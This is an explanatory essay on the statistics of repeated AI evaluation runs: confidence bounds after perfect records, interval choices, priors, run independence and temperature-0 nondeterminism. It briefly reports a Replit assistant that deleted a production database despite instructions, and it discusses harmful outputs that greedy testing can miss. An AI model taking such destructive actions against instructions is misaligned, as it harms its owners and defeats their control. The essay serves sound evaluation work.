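# What repeated trials can show about the predictability of AI systems

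## What is being claimed when repeated runs agree?

Evaluators of AI systems often give a system the same task several times and compare the results. Most of the systems they test are language models or agents. A language model is a program that continues a text by computing what is likely to come next, and an agent is a language model with access to tools such as a web browser or a database. Both can behave differently when given the same task again. When all the results match, evaluators tend to use "stable", "reliable" and "predictable" interchangeably to describe the system, though a few matching results support some of these descriptions much better than others.

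### Why the same prompt can give different outputs

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. The software then draws a token at random according to those probabilities and appends it to the text. Two runs from the same prompt can therefore diverge at any token, and from then on they continue different texts.

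A setting called temperature controls how much the sampled tokens vary. The formula divides every score by the temperature T before converting the scores to probabilities, so a token with score zᵢ gets probability exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T). If there are only two possible tokens, with probabilities of 90% and 10% at T = 1, the probabilities become roughly 99% and 1% at T = 0.5, and 75% and 25% at T = 2. As T approaches zero, the probability of choosing the top-scoring token approaches 100%, so the output should be identical each time. It sometimes still differs, because tiny rounding differences in the arithmetic can change which of two nearly tied tokens scores higher.

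With an agent, a different draw can change more than the wording. One changed word in a database query can bring back different rows, the agent's next step depends on those rows, and the two runs drift further apart. Anthropic warns in *Demystifying evals for AI agents* that an agent's mistakes can carry over from step to step and compound.

A run, or trial, is one complete attempt at a task, from the prompt to the scored outcome. The condition is everything the evaluator holds fixed across a set of runs: model version, prompt, tools, settings and environment. Anthropic points out that anyone who evaluates an agent evaluates the model together with its harness, so changing the harness, the program that gives the model its inputs and carries out its tool calls, creates a new condition even if the model stays the same.

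The outcome is the state of the environment when the run ends, which may differ from the agent's own account of it. A flight-booking agent may finish by writing that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. A grader (some code, another model or a person) scores that outcome, in the simplest case as success or failure.

### Ten refusals and five conclusions

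Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether an agent that can edit a company's customer database will follow the company's rule that a person must confirm any deletion beforehand. The evaluator asks the agent to clear old customer records but gives no confirmation, then checks the agent's reply and the database. The run counts as a success if the agent declined and all the records are still there. The evaluator runs this test ten times, restoring the starting state between runs, and the agent declines every time.

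Although the case is invented, the worry behind it is real. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) mentions an assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions not to.

Ten refusals in ten runs are an instance of perfect convergence, meaning that every run in the set received the same scored outcome. People draw at least five conclusions from a result like this, and each asks more of the evidence than the one above it:

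1. These ten runs agreed.
2. The next run would probably agree as well.
3. Rewording the request would not change the outcome.
4. The agent would decline in other situations too.
5. An observer can say in advance what the agent will do.

The ten runs were recorded as agreeing. If the grader worked, they did agree, and that stays true whatever the agent does tomorrow. Their agreement bears on repeatability, which is the agreement of outcomes when someone runs the same condition again.

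A claim about the next run is an inference from runs that have happened to one that has not. It depends on the success rate, which is the long-run share of runs in this condition that would succeed, here by ending in a refusal. Nobody observes this rate directly. Reliability is the probability that another run in the same condition succeeds.

An agent can give the same result on every run without being reliable. If the agent declines to delete the records with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, two runs agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². That is 82% at p = 0.9 and 50% at p = 0.5. At p = 0 it is 100%, because the agent deletes the records every time, but its reliability is zero.

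The claim about rewording concerns robustness, which is the agreement of outcomes when someone changes details that should not matter, such as the phrasing of the request or the order of the options. A robust agent treats "purge stale client entries" and "clear old customer records" alike because they ask for the same thing. Repeating a single wording cannot test this, however many runs there are. Someone also has to decide which details should not matter, and this is not always obvious. Adding "this is urgent" should make no difference to a rule that requires confirmation, but adding "the manager approved this by phone" might, depending on what the company accepts as confirmation.

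The claim that the agent would decline in other situations covers changes that do matter. The request might concern emails instead of customer records, or the deletion might be one step in a job of fifty. In some of these situations the agent should go ahead, because the confirmation is on file. An agent that refuses every request would also have scored ten out of ten. For this reason, Anthropic recommends that evaluators test both cases where a behaviour should occur and cases where it should not.

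The conclusion about the observer differs from the others because it concerns a person as well as the agent. Predictability is how well someone can say in advance what the system will do, including in conditions not yet tested. If p(c) is the probability that the agent declines in condition c, then a claim about the next run concerns a single value of p. A claim about rewording is that p barely changes across near-identical conditions, and a claim about other situations is that p stays high across a much wider set. Predictability requires that someone has a forecast q(c) that matches what happens in c, whether p(c) is high or low.

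An agent that declines in some situations and deletes in others can therefore be highly predictable to an observer who knows which situations lead to which action. An agent that would decline in every situation may still be unpredictable to someone who has watched it ten times and has no grounds for expecting the same behavior elsewhere. So the five conclusions are ranked by how much evidence they need, not by strict logical implication.

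### Same conditions and changed conditions

Metrologists, who study measurement, have separate terms for repeating a measurement under the same conditions and under different ones. In its international vocabulary, the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology uses *repeatability condition of measurement* for repeated measurements of the same or similar objects with the same procedure, measuring system and operators, in the same place and within a short time. It defines a *reproducibility condition* as involving different locations, operators and measuring systems.

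ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results*, an international standard, treats the two as the ends of a scale. Results vary least when every influential factor is held constant, most when all the factors are allowed to vary, and by an intermediate amount when only some are. The ten refusals agreed under the conditions where disagreement was least likely, because the evaluator fixed everything that could be fixed.

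ISO restricts the standard to results on a continuous scale, such as a weight or a concentration, so its formulas do not transfer directly to refusals, which are yes-or-no results. The distinction still applies, as does JCGM's request that a specification state, as far as practical, which conditions changed and which did not. Without that list, "ten out of ten" is hard to interpret. The requirement of a short time is also relevant to AI testing, because a provider can update a model without changing its public name.

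ISO also distinguishes precision, the closeness of repeated results to one another, from trueness, the closeness of their average to the correct value. A kitchen scale that shows 40 grams too much every time is precise but lacks trueness. Likewise, agreement among an AI system's runs is not evidence that their shared result is correct.

Psychologists who build questionnaires make a similar distinction. Test-retest reliability is the agreement between two sittings of the same questionnaire by the same people. Parallel-forms reliability is the agreement between two versions that differ in wording but should measure the same trait. (In this literature, "reliability" means consistency of scores, not success.) *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) applies both to language models, treating separate runs of one prompt as retests and altered versions of the prompt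 as parallel forms. The ten refusals come from one test and nine retests, and nobody has yet tested the agent with an altered version of the prompt.

### Variation and unpredictability

Whether a system's behavior varies from run to run does not determine whether it is predictable.

Nobody can predict a single toss of a fair coin correctly more than half the time, but 1,000 tosses will give between 469 and 531 heads about 95% of the time. Similarly, an agent that deleted the records at a steady rate of three runs in ten would be a bad agent, but its owner could predict fairly accurately how many deletions to expect in a thousand requests.

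A system can respond to the same input in the same way every time and still be hard to predict on a new input. A cryptographic hash function, for example, turns any text into a string of fixed length. The same text always gives the same string, but changing one letter changes the whole string, and no person can work out the new one without running the procedure. An AI agent could behave similarly. At temperature zero, it might decline on every run when asked to delete "old customer records" but comply on every run when asked to delete "stale customer records". Ten runs of either wording would agree perfectly, but someone who had seen only the refusals and expected the same for the other wording would be wrong every time.

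A harmless real case is somewhat similar. GPT-5, Claude and other models respond as if a seahorse emoji existed, although there is none. duncan.dev's *llms and the seahorse emoji* links to Theia Vogel's analysis of why. A tester who had checked only the emoji of other sea animals would have had little reason to expect this behavior.

Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, separate the two sources of difficulty using terms from uncertainty theory. Aleatory uncertainty comes from randomness in the system itself, so more observation does not remove it. A person can understand a die completely and still not know the next roll. Epistemic uncertainty comes from having seen too little. In one of their experiments, participants studied a fictional program that sorts coloured shapes into two classes. It put blue circles sometimes in one class and sometimes in the other,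 and the examples included no blue triangles. More examples of blue circles would improve estimates of how often they go in each class, but would not show where the next one will go. A few examples of blue triangles might be enough to show how the program classifies them all. Ten runs of one request are like ten examples of the same shape. They show something about how much the agent's response to that request varies, but do not reduce uncertainty about requests outside the test.

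*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defines the unpredictability of a system as the lowest expected error that any forecaster from a given family can reach with a limited budget of resources such as data and computing power. A system's predictability therefore depends on the information and resources available to the forecaster. One suitable measure of error is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, counted as 1 or 0. For a biased coin that lands heads 70% of the time, the best possible forecast is 0.7 on every toss, and its expected score is 0.7 × (0.7 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.7 − 0)² = 0.21. No forecaster can expect to do better, because the remaining error is aleatory. A fully deterministic system has an unpredictability of zero if the family contains every computable forecaster, though finding the right one may be infeasible in practice.

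Under this definition, a success rate alone doesn't show how predictable a system is. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* illustrates this with six imaginary self-driving systems, all with the same average performance of 62.5%. The results of one depend almost entirely on how winding the road is, those of another on fog, and those of two more on both. The last two show no pattern that a simple formula using those features could capture. A passenger who knows the route and the weather can predict how well the first four will perform and plan accordingly. A system that always fails is also perfectly predictable, because a forecast of failure is always right. *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022) distinguishes predictability from reliability for the same reason.

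Scoring an observer's written forecasts is a better guide to whether they can predict a system than their own sense that they can. Schuff and colleagues showed participants 20 outputs of a simple program that labels restaurant reviews as positive or negative, and added random noise to some versions of it. The noise made participants' predictions worse, but they did not rate the program as less predictable. Only 25 people saw each noisy version, so the study could have missed a modest drop in the ratings, and across the whole study the ratings did give some indication of who would predict well. Still, someone who has watched a system refuse ten times and feels sure it will refuse an eleventh time has not yet shown that they can predict it.

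*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* lists three possible forecasters: humans, a separate model trained on past results, and the system itself. Some authors use "predictability" only when the system itself is the forecaster. Rabanser and colleagues, for example, use the word for an agent's ability to recognise when it is likely to fail, and treat it as one part of reliability, a broader notion. The ten refusals provide almost no evidence about predictability in that sense, because the agent had no failures to foresee.

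## What does a perfect score in a few runs say about the success rate?

If declining counts as success and an agent declines in all ten runs, its observed success rate is 100%, but its true success rate may be lower. Assuming the runs are independent, an agent that declines 90% of the time has about a 35% chance of declining ten times in a row, and one that declines 70% of the time has about a 3% chance.

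The calculations here assume that all the runs took place in one condition, that the success rate was the same in each, and that the runs were independent. If the runs were correlated, ten of them provide less information than ten independent runs would.

### The exact bound

If the success rate is p, the probability that n runs all succeed is pⁿ. For ten runs, that probability is 35% at a success rate of 90%, 11% at 80% and 3% at 70%.

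To turn this into a bound, the evaluator chooses how unlikely a perfect score must be under a given success rate before ruling that rate out. The threshold is usually 5%. Solving pⁿ = 0.05 for p gives p = 0.05^(1/n), which is 74.1% for ten runs. An agent with a lower success rate would succeed in all ten runs less than 5% of the time, so the evaluator rules those rates out. Statisticians call this value the one-sided 95% lower confidence bound, "one-sided" because it sets a minimum for the success rate but no maximum.

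In *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, Carter and Woolson (2004) derive the same formula for small trials of new medical treatments. They count harmful events instead of successes, so their version gives an upper limit of 1 − α^(1/n) on the event rate, where α is the accepted risk of error, here 0.05.

| Runs, all successful | Lower bound on success rate | Highest failure rate not ruled out |
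|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37% | 63% |
| 5 | 55% | 45% |
| 10 | 74% | 26% |
| 20 | 86% | 14% |
| 50 | 94.2% | 5.8% |
| 100 | 97.0% | 3.0% |

An agent that completes three runs without a failure may still fail more often than it succeeds. Even after ten clean runs, the evaluator cannot rule out that the agent would delete the records in one run out of four.

The "95%" describes the method. An evaluator who always computes the lower bound this way will set it above the true success rate at most 5% of the time, whatever the agent. This does not mean that this particular agent's success rate has a 95% chance of being above 74%. Calculating that chance would require some view of which success rates were plausible before the test.

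The bound is also a poor estimate of the actual failure rate, because it is the highest rate that fits the record reasonably well, and the actual rate may be much lower. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, explain to surgeons that a short series of operations has a higher upper limit than a long one, but that this does not make the operations in the short series more dangerous. As a single best estimate after n clean runs, Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, suggest 2/(5n), a simple approximation to the estimate that minimises the largest expected error. For ten clean runs, this gives a failure rate of 4%, far below the upper bound of 26%.

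### The rule of three

After n runs without a failure, the highest failure rate not ruled out is about 3/n. Eypasch and colleagues take this "rule of three" from a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* reports that doctors discussed the rule in print in 1975, and describes its present use for side effects that never appeared in a drug's trials.

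The rule follows from the exact bound. Let f be the failure rate, so the success rate is 1 − f and the equation becomes (1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − f) = ln 0.05, which is −2.996, or nearly −3. When f is small, ln(1 − f) is very close to −f, so −nf ≈ −3 and f ≈ 3/n.

The approximation is good when f is small, and f is small only after many clean runs. At n = 100 the rule and the exact formula both give 3.0%. At n = 20 they give 15% and 14%. At n = 10 they give 30% and 26%, because ln(1 − 0.26) is about −0.30, not the −0.26 that the approximation assumes. At n = 3 the rule gives 100%, which is useless. The rule is always cautious, in that it overstates the failure rate that remains possible. Eypasch and colleagues restrict it to n above 30. For the small counts common in AI testing, the exact formula is just as easy to type into a spreadsheet.

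Surgeons had a problem much like that of the evaluator with ten refusals. Eypasch and colleagues looked at published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel. The rule of three put the upper limit on the risk anywhere from 4 in 1,000 to 12 in 100, depending on the size of the series, so some series could not rule out a risk that no surgeon would accept.

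### How many clean runs a claim needs

An evaluator can use the same equation to plan a test. To show with 95% confidence that the success rate is at least p₀, the evaluator needs n runs with no failures, where p₀ⁿ ≤ 0.05. The smallest such n is ln 0.05 / ln p₀, rounded up.

| Success rate to show | Clean runs needed | True success rate that gives an even chance of such a record |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 97.6% |
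| 95% | 59 | 98.8% |
| 99% | 299 | 99.8% |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 99.98% |

Cutting the tolerated failure rate to a tenth of its value requires about ten times as many runs. At ten minutes each, 29 consecutive runs take about five hours and 2,995 take almost three weeks.

As the last column shows, an agent can meet the claimed success rate and still be likely to fail the test. An agent with a true success rate of exactly 99% has only a 5% chance of getting through 299 runs without a failure. To have an even chance of passing, an agent must fail only about a quarter as often as the claim allows. Even an agent with a true success rate of 95%, well above 90%, would complete 29 clean runs only 23% of the time. An evaluator can make the test less likely to reject such an agent by deciding beforehand to allow one failure, but showing a success rate of at least 90% then takes 46 runs instead of 29.

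A lower confidence level requires fewer runs and may be enough for early screening. Carter and Woolson give the example of cisplatin, a cancer drug that causes irreversible hearing loss in up to 31% of patients at a certain dose. To select add-on treatments worth studying further, they accept 90% confidence that the rate is below 31%. Seven patients, all without hearing loss, are enough, since the chance of that result at a 31% rate is about 7% (0.69⁷). Such a result can justify a larger trial, but it would be a weak basis for telling patients that the add-on protects their hearing.

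### Why the textbook error bar vanishes

Many evaluators compute their error bars with a different formula, the Wald interval, which most introductory statistics courses teach. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed share of successes, p̂, where the standard error is √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n). It relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), by which the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve.

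For nine successes in ten runs, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/10), or 9.5 percentage points, and the interval runs from 71% to 109%, which is impossible for a success rate. For ten in ten, 1 − p̂ is zero, so the standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to the single point 100%. One more success has raised the lower limit from 71% to 100%. One success in a single run would give the same interval as ten in ten.

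The mistake is substituting p̂ for p. The true standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), depends on the true success rate p, which is unknown. For an agent with a 90% success rate, the standard error over ten runs is 9.5 percentage points, whatever the results of those runs. Substituting p̂ estimates the standard error from the sample, and that estimate is zero when every run succeeds.

Statisticians judge an interval by its coverage, which is how often it contains the true value over many repeated samples. A 95% interval should do so 95% of the time. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, show that for any fixed number of trials, the coverage of the Wald interval falls to zero as the true rate approaches 0% or 100%. For example, suppose an agent's true success rate is 99%. Ten runs will all succeed just over 90% of the time, and each time the interval will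 be the single point 100%, which misses the true rate. The "95%" interval therefore contains the true rate less than 10% of the time.

Adding runs does not always improve the interval's coverage. Brown and colleagues calculate that for an event with a true rate of 0.5%, coverage climbs to 94.5% at 591 trials and then drops to 79.2% at 592. Many textbooks warn readers to use the formula only when np and n(1 − p) are both at least 5, but checking that condition requires knowing p, the true success rate. An agent with a 90% success rate would need 50 runs to meet it.

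Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested how much this matters for evaluations of language models. They drew 100 true success rates at random, with every rate from 0% to 100% equally likely. For each rate, they simulated 200 sets of results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 results), and they repeated the experiment five times. They computed intervals by several methods and counted how often each method's intervals contained the true rate. Wald intervals contained it less often than they should have at every size, and the shortfall was largest at the small sizes. Even with 100 results, the 95% Wald intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

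The bootstrap, a popular alternative, failed too. It estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples at random from the observed results. If all ten results are successes, every new sample contains only successes, so this interval also has zero width.

The Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval both did well, and Bowyer and colleagues recommend either. Their simulation favours the Bayesian interval because it drew the true success rates from the same uniform distribution that the Bayesian calculation assumes, which guaranteed correct average coverage. When the two distributions differed, the Bayesian interval generally still did no worse than the Wald interval. Averaging over all rates also makes the Wald interval look better than it is for a system that nearly always succeeds, since many of the simulated systems had middling success rates, where the Wald formula is least bad.

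Each result in these simulations represents one question in a benchmark, not one of several runs of the same question. The arithmetic is the same in both cases if the results are independent and share one success rate.

### Three intervals for ten out of ten

The Wilson interval avoids the mistake in the textbook formula by computing the standard error from each candidate value of p instead of from the observed share, p̂. It includes every p whose distance from p̂ is at most 1.96 standard errors. For a perfect record, p̂ = 1, so the condition is (1 − p)² ≤ 1.96² × p(1 − p)/n, which simplifies to p ≥ n/(n + 3.84). With ten runs, the lower limit is 10/13.84, or about 72%.

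The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities, as the 74% bound does, but its lower limit for ten successes in ten runs is 69%. This is because a two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side, so the lower limit is 0.025^(1/10) instead of 0.05^(1/10). After a perfect record the upper limit is 100%, so only the lower limit can be wrong. GraphPad's *The meaning of “95% confidence” when the numerator is zero* makes the same point about records with no events, where an interval labelled 95% gives 97.5% confidence. The same ten runs can be reported with a lower limit of 69% or 74%, so comparing reports requires knowing which convention each one uses.

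A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a probability distribution that describes how plausible the evaluator considered each success rate before the test. The uniform prior treats all rates as equally likely. After n successes in n runs, the evaluator weights each rate p by pⁿ, the probability of that result at that rate, and rescales the weights to add up to one. In the resulting distribution, called the posterior, the probability that the success rate is below p is p^(n+1). For ten runs, 2.5% of the posterior lies below 0.025^(1/11), so the lower limit is 72%.

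Statisticians disagree about which of these intervals to prefer. Bowyer and colleagues consider Clopper-Pearson too wide, and Brown and colleagues recommend either Wilson or a Bayesian interval with a different prior, the Jeffreys prior, for 40 trials or fewer. The Wilson interval is slightly optimistic here, because an agent with a success rate just under its 72% lower limit would produce ten clean runs 3.9% of the time, more than the intended 2.5%. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Wilson coverage falls to 89% at worst, with 11 trials and a true rate of 95%. Clopper-Pearson coverage almost never falls below 95%, and the intervals are only modestly wider. *Two-sided confidence interval of a binomial proportion* (2021) recommends Clopper-Pearson for that kind of guarantee in strictly regulated fields such as clinical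 trials. A safety claim about an agent that can delete a company's data seems closer to that case than to an ordinary benchmark score. With ten runs, the choice among the three intervals changes the lower limit by about three percentage points, while using any of them instead of the textbook formula changes it by about thirty.

### The chance that the next run succeeds

An owner deciding whether to let the agent handle one more request may care less about a lower bound on the success rate than about the probability that the next run succeeds. Pierre-Simon Laplace derived a formula for this probability in the eighteenth century, now called Laplace's rule of succession. With a uniform prior on the success rate p, the posterior after n successes in n runs has density (n + 1)pⁿ. The probability that the next run succeeds is the average of p under that density, (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes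 in ten runs, this is 11/12, or about 92%.

The probability that the next m runs all succeed is the average of pᵐ, which is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After ten successes, the chance of ten more in a row is 11/21, or 52%, and the chance of a hundred more in a row is 11/111, or 10%. An owner can therefore be fairly confident that the next request will succeed and still expect at least one failure in the next hundred.

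These figures are averages over many possible agents. An agent with a steady success rate of 11/12 would complete a hundred runs without a failure only about once in 6,000 attempts. The rule gives 10% because some of the agents that could have produced the ten successes have success rates much higher than 11/12.

*J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) traces a long-standing objection to Laplace's formula. However many successes came before, the probability that the next m runs all succeed falls towards zero as m grows. The formula can therefore never support the conclusion that something always happens. The nineteenth-century mathematician Augustus De Morgan noted that after 100 confirming cases, the odds are still 1,000 to 101 against the next 1,000 all agreeing. He thought the calculation was sound for someone who knows only those cases, and he called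 such probabilities "merely minima, which may be augmented by other sources of knowledge".

### How the prior changes the answer

In 1932 the British scientist J. B. S. Haldane proposed a prior that gives half the probability to a success rate of exactly 100% and spreads the other half uniformly over all possible rates. If the rate is exactly 100%, n successes in n runs are certain, whereas under the uniform prior their average probability is 1/(n + 1). Observing n successes in n runs therefore multiplies the odds in favour of an exact 100% rate by n + 1. After ten successes in ten runs, the probability of that rate has risen from 1/2 to 11/12.

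With that prior and the same ten observed runs, the probability that the next run succeeds rises from 92% to 99.3%, and the probability that the next hundred all succeed rises from 10% to 92%.

An evaluator might instead suspect that the agent either always succeeds or always fails, without knowing which. Wagenmakers and colleagues describe a prior for this case too, with a quarter of the probability on "always succeeds", a quarter on "always fails" and half on the uniform distribution. One run leaves the probability that the agent always does the same thing at 50%, because a single outcome can't show whether outcomes vary. Ten successes in ten runs raise it to 85%. *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (2008) recounts that Jeffreys, after whom the Jeffreys prior is named, also reserved probability for both extremes.

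Even priors that statisticians designed to express ignorance give different results after a perfect record. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) compares a family of them, from the uniform prior to priors that put almost all their probability near 0% and 100%. After ten clean trials, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 23.8% under the uniform prior, about 17% under the Jeffreys prior, and arbitrarily close to zero at the far end of the family. These priors would usually give similar answers if the sample included failures, but a perfect record cannot correct a prior that favours very low failure rates.

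Winkler and colleagues conclude that analysts should use what they already know. Their example is a contrast agent, which doctors inject to make tissue visible on X-rays. An older agent causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and none of the first 167 patients given a new agent has reacted. The rule of three puts the upper limit on the new agent's risk at 1.8%, twelve times the risk of the old one. If doctors expect the new agent to be about as safe as the old one, and are 95% sure that its risk is less than five times as high, the upper limit falls to 0.11%.

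They also show that a cautious bound can mislead when used in another calculation. A screening test for rare metabolic disorders had given about 13,000 correct negative results when the newborn daughter of one of them, Smith, became the first to test positive. Her probability of having the disorder was 5.3% using their best estimate of the false-alarm rate, but only 1.8% using the rule of three's upper limit, so the higher false-alarm rate understated her risk.

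Bowyer and colleagues are more wary of informative priors, because good prior information about a language model is often missing or unreliable, and an arbitrary prior can bias the result. This is a particular concern in a safety test. If the evaluator assumes beforehand that the agent almost certainly obeys the confirmation rule, ten refusals will appear to confirm it, even though the conclusion comes mostly from the assumption.

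A strong prior is justified when the evaluator has evidence for it apart from the runs. If the database software rejects any deletion without a recorded confirmation, and the evaluator has read the code and found no way round that check, a success rate of 100% is a reasonable hypothesis before the first run. Hundreds of earlier runs of the same model with a nearly identical prompt would also justify a prior that favours high rates, though not necessarily a rate of exactly 100%. A provider's assurance that the model is careful would justify only a much weaker one. When the model itself makes the decision and the software samples its tokens at random, a rate of exactly 100% is hard to defend, because the usual formula gives every token some probability, however small.

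### What small counts do establish

One successful run is enough to show that an agent can do something, provided that the grader scored it correctly. For example, a single break-in shows that an agent can break into a test server, even though one success in one run puts the lower bound on the success rate at only 5%. Similarly, a single unconfirmed deletion refutes the claim that the agent never deletes without confirmation, although no number of refusals could prove that claim by sampling alone.

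A few runs can also distinguish between success rates that are far apart. An agent that declined only half the time would decline ten times in a row with probability 0.5¹⁰, about 1 in 1,000. Ten refusals in ten runs are therefore strong evidence against a success rate near 50%, but weak evidence against a rate of 90%, which would produce the same record 35% of the time.

Ten successes in ten runs are over 900 times as likely from an agent with a 99% success rate as from one with a 50% rate, but only 2.6 times as likely as from one with a 90% rate. An evaluator would need 32 successes in a row for the result to be 20 times as likely from the 99% agent as from the 90% agent.

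This matters more if the owner will use the agent often. An agent that wrongly deletes the records in one run out of twenty will pass a ten-run test 60% of the time. If it then receives a thousand such requests, its owner should expect about fifty wrongful deletions.

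## When do ten runs count as ten pieces of evidence?

The lower bound of 74% for ten successes in ten runs assumes that the runs are independent, meaning that the result of one run would not help predict another if the success rate were already known. If the last nine runs only repeat the result of the first, they add no evidence, and the lower bound is 5%, the same as for one success in one run.

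### How a test can copy its own result

Greedy decoding, in which the software always takes the highest-scoring token, is one way to get ten copies of the same run. Most software does this when the temperature setting is 0. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes a customer-support agent whose next token decides its next action. At a temperature of 1, the agent looks up the order with probability 63.7%, passes the case to a person with 20.2%, asks a question with 14.2% and denies the request with 1.9%. An agent that sampled from these probabilities would look up the order in all ten runs only about 1% of the time. With greedy decoding it would look up the order in every run, and the ten results would not show that the model had given more than a third of the probability to other actions.

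A fixed seed has the same effect at any temperature. Software draws tokens with a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm whose output looks random but is determined by a starting number, the seed. As Hydari and Iqbal explain, the software divides the interval from 0 to 1 into segments as long as the tokens' probabilities, then picks the token whose segment contains the generator's number. If an evaluator resets the seed to 42 before every run, the generator repeats the same numbers, and all ten runs are identical as long as everything else in the computation is also the same. If the evaluator sets the seed only once, before the first run, the generator continues through its sequence, so each run uses different numbers and the evaluator can still reproduce the whole set later.

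Some evaluation software also saves each response and returns the saved one when the same request comes in again, which saves money. With such a cache switched on, only the first run reaches the model. (The key-value cache inside a language model is harmless in this respect. It stores intermediate results for earlier tokens, but the model still computes each new one.)

Runs can also influence each other through the environment. Suppose the agent in the deletion test ends its first run by writing in the company's task log that it declined because there was no confirmation. If the evaluator does not clear the log, the agent can read that note in later runs and follow it, so all ten refusals may result from a single decision. Similarly, if the agent deletes the records in the first run and nobody restores them, the grader will find them missing after every run and record ten failures.

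Comparing the transcripts catches some of these problems. Ten sampled answers of several hundred words are very unlikely to match word for word, so identical transcripts suggest a fixed seed or a cache. The runs may not be independent even if the transcripts differ, since an agent that follows an old note may phrase its refusal differently each time.

### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee identical outputs

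If the owner will also use the agent at temperature 0, one run is enough to show what it will do with a given request only if the computation repeats exactly, which it does not do on most shared servers.

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order of additions can change a total. With three significant digits, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 leaves it there. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) show in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* that adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in different orders gives two different totals in BF16, a 16-bit number format common in language models.

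The order changes because a server processes many users' requests together in batches, and the software splits up its sums differently for batches of different sizes. Batch size varies unpredictably with the load on the server, so the same request can get a different answer depending on how many others arrive at the same time. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, argued in September 2025 that this variation in batch size is the main cause. In the passages that Willison (2025) quotes, the company rejects the usual explanation, that a chip's parallel cores finish their work in an unpredictable order, because the typical computation contains almost no step where that order matters.

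LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports tests that support this explanation. SGLang is open-source software for running language models on servers. In 50 trials with varying batches, a small open model, Qwen3-8B, produced between 1 and 18 distinct outputs, depending on the prompts and the software component used. When LMSYS switched on a mode that keeps the order of additions the same for every batch size, each test produced only one distinct output. This mode made the model about a third slower on average with two of the three components, and slower still with the other.

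Rounding affects which token is chosen only when the top tokens are nearly tied. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, while "have" led "know" by 46.65% to 46.64% in another. Greedy decoding picked a different word in each run, and the two answers diverged from there.

The effect on scores can be large. Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. One was a small reasoning model, which writes out long working before it answers and so has more opportunities for a near-tie. Across the 12 combinations, its accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points in BF16 and zero in the 32-bit format FP32. For the two models that do not write out long working, the standard deviation in BF16 was below 2 points.

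Ten runs at temperature 0 on a shared server can differ, but they are not independent samples. Their differences show how the agent responds to small changes in the arithmetic, which is a poor guide to how often it would choose each action when sampling. Ten runs on a quiet server at night might also share the same batch sizes, and so agree more often than ten runs spread over a busy week.

### Does deterministic testing mislead evaluators?

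*Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) argues that it does. The paper accepts that exact repetition is useful for debugging, but objects to making it the normal way to evaluate or use a language model. It also cites 2024 tests in which accuracy at temperature 0 shifted by double-digit percentages between repeated runs, so the variation was known before Thinking Machines Lab explained it.

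Their main argument concerns rare harmful outputs. Suppose a model's greedy response to a prompt is harmless, but 1% of its sampled responses are harmful. An evaluator who repeats a greedy test will never find the risk, while a user who samples 16 responses has a 15% chance of getting at least one harmful one (1 − 0.99¹⁶). The argument is correct, and it would apply to the ten refusals if the evaluator had collected them at temperature 0 and the owner then used the agent at temperature 1.

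The experiments in *Stochastic CHAOS* are less convincing. To show that greedy decoding hides ability, the paper compares one greedy answer with the majority vote of 10 or 16 sampled answers. But voting itself raises accuracy. If each sampled answer to a yes-or-no question is right 60% of the time, the majority of nine is right 73% of the time. The safety comparison has a similar problem. For one model, the paper reports harmful responses 3% of the time with greedy decoding, and at least one harmful response in eight samples 28% of the time. If every prompt had a 3% chance of a harmful response on each sample, eight samples would include at least one 22% of the time. The numbers deserve little weight, because the caption to these safety figures refers to "our simulations" and one of the accuracy charts is still labeled "Placeholder".

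A fairer test compares a single greedy run with a single sampled run, and a study of coding agents provides this comparison.

### Ten runs of 500 coding tasks

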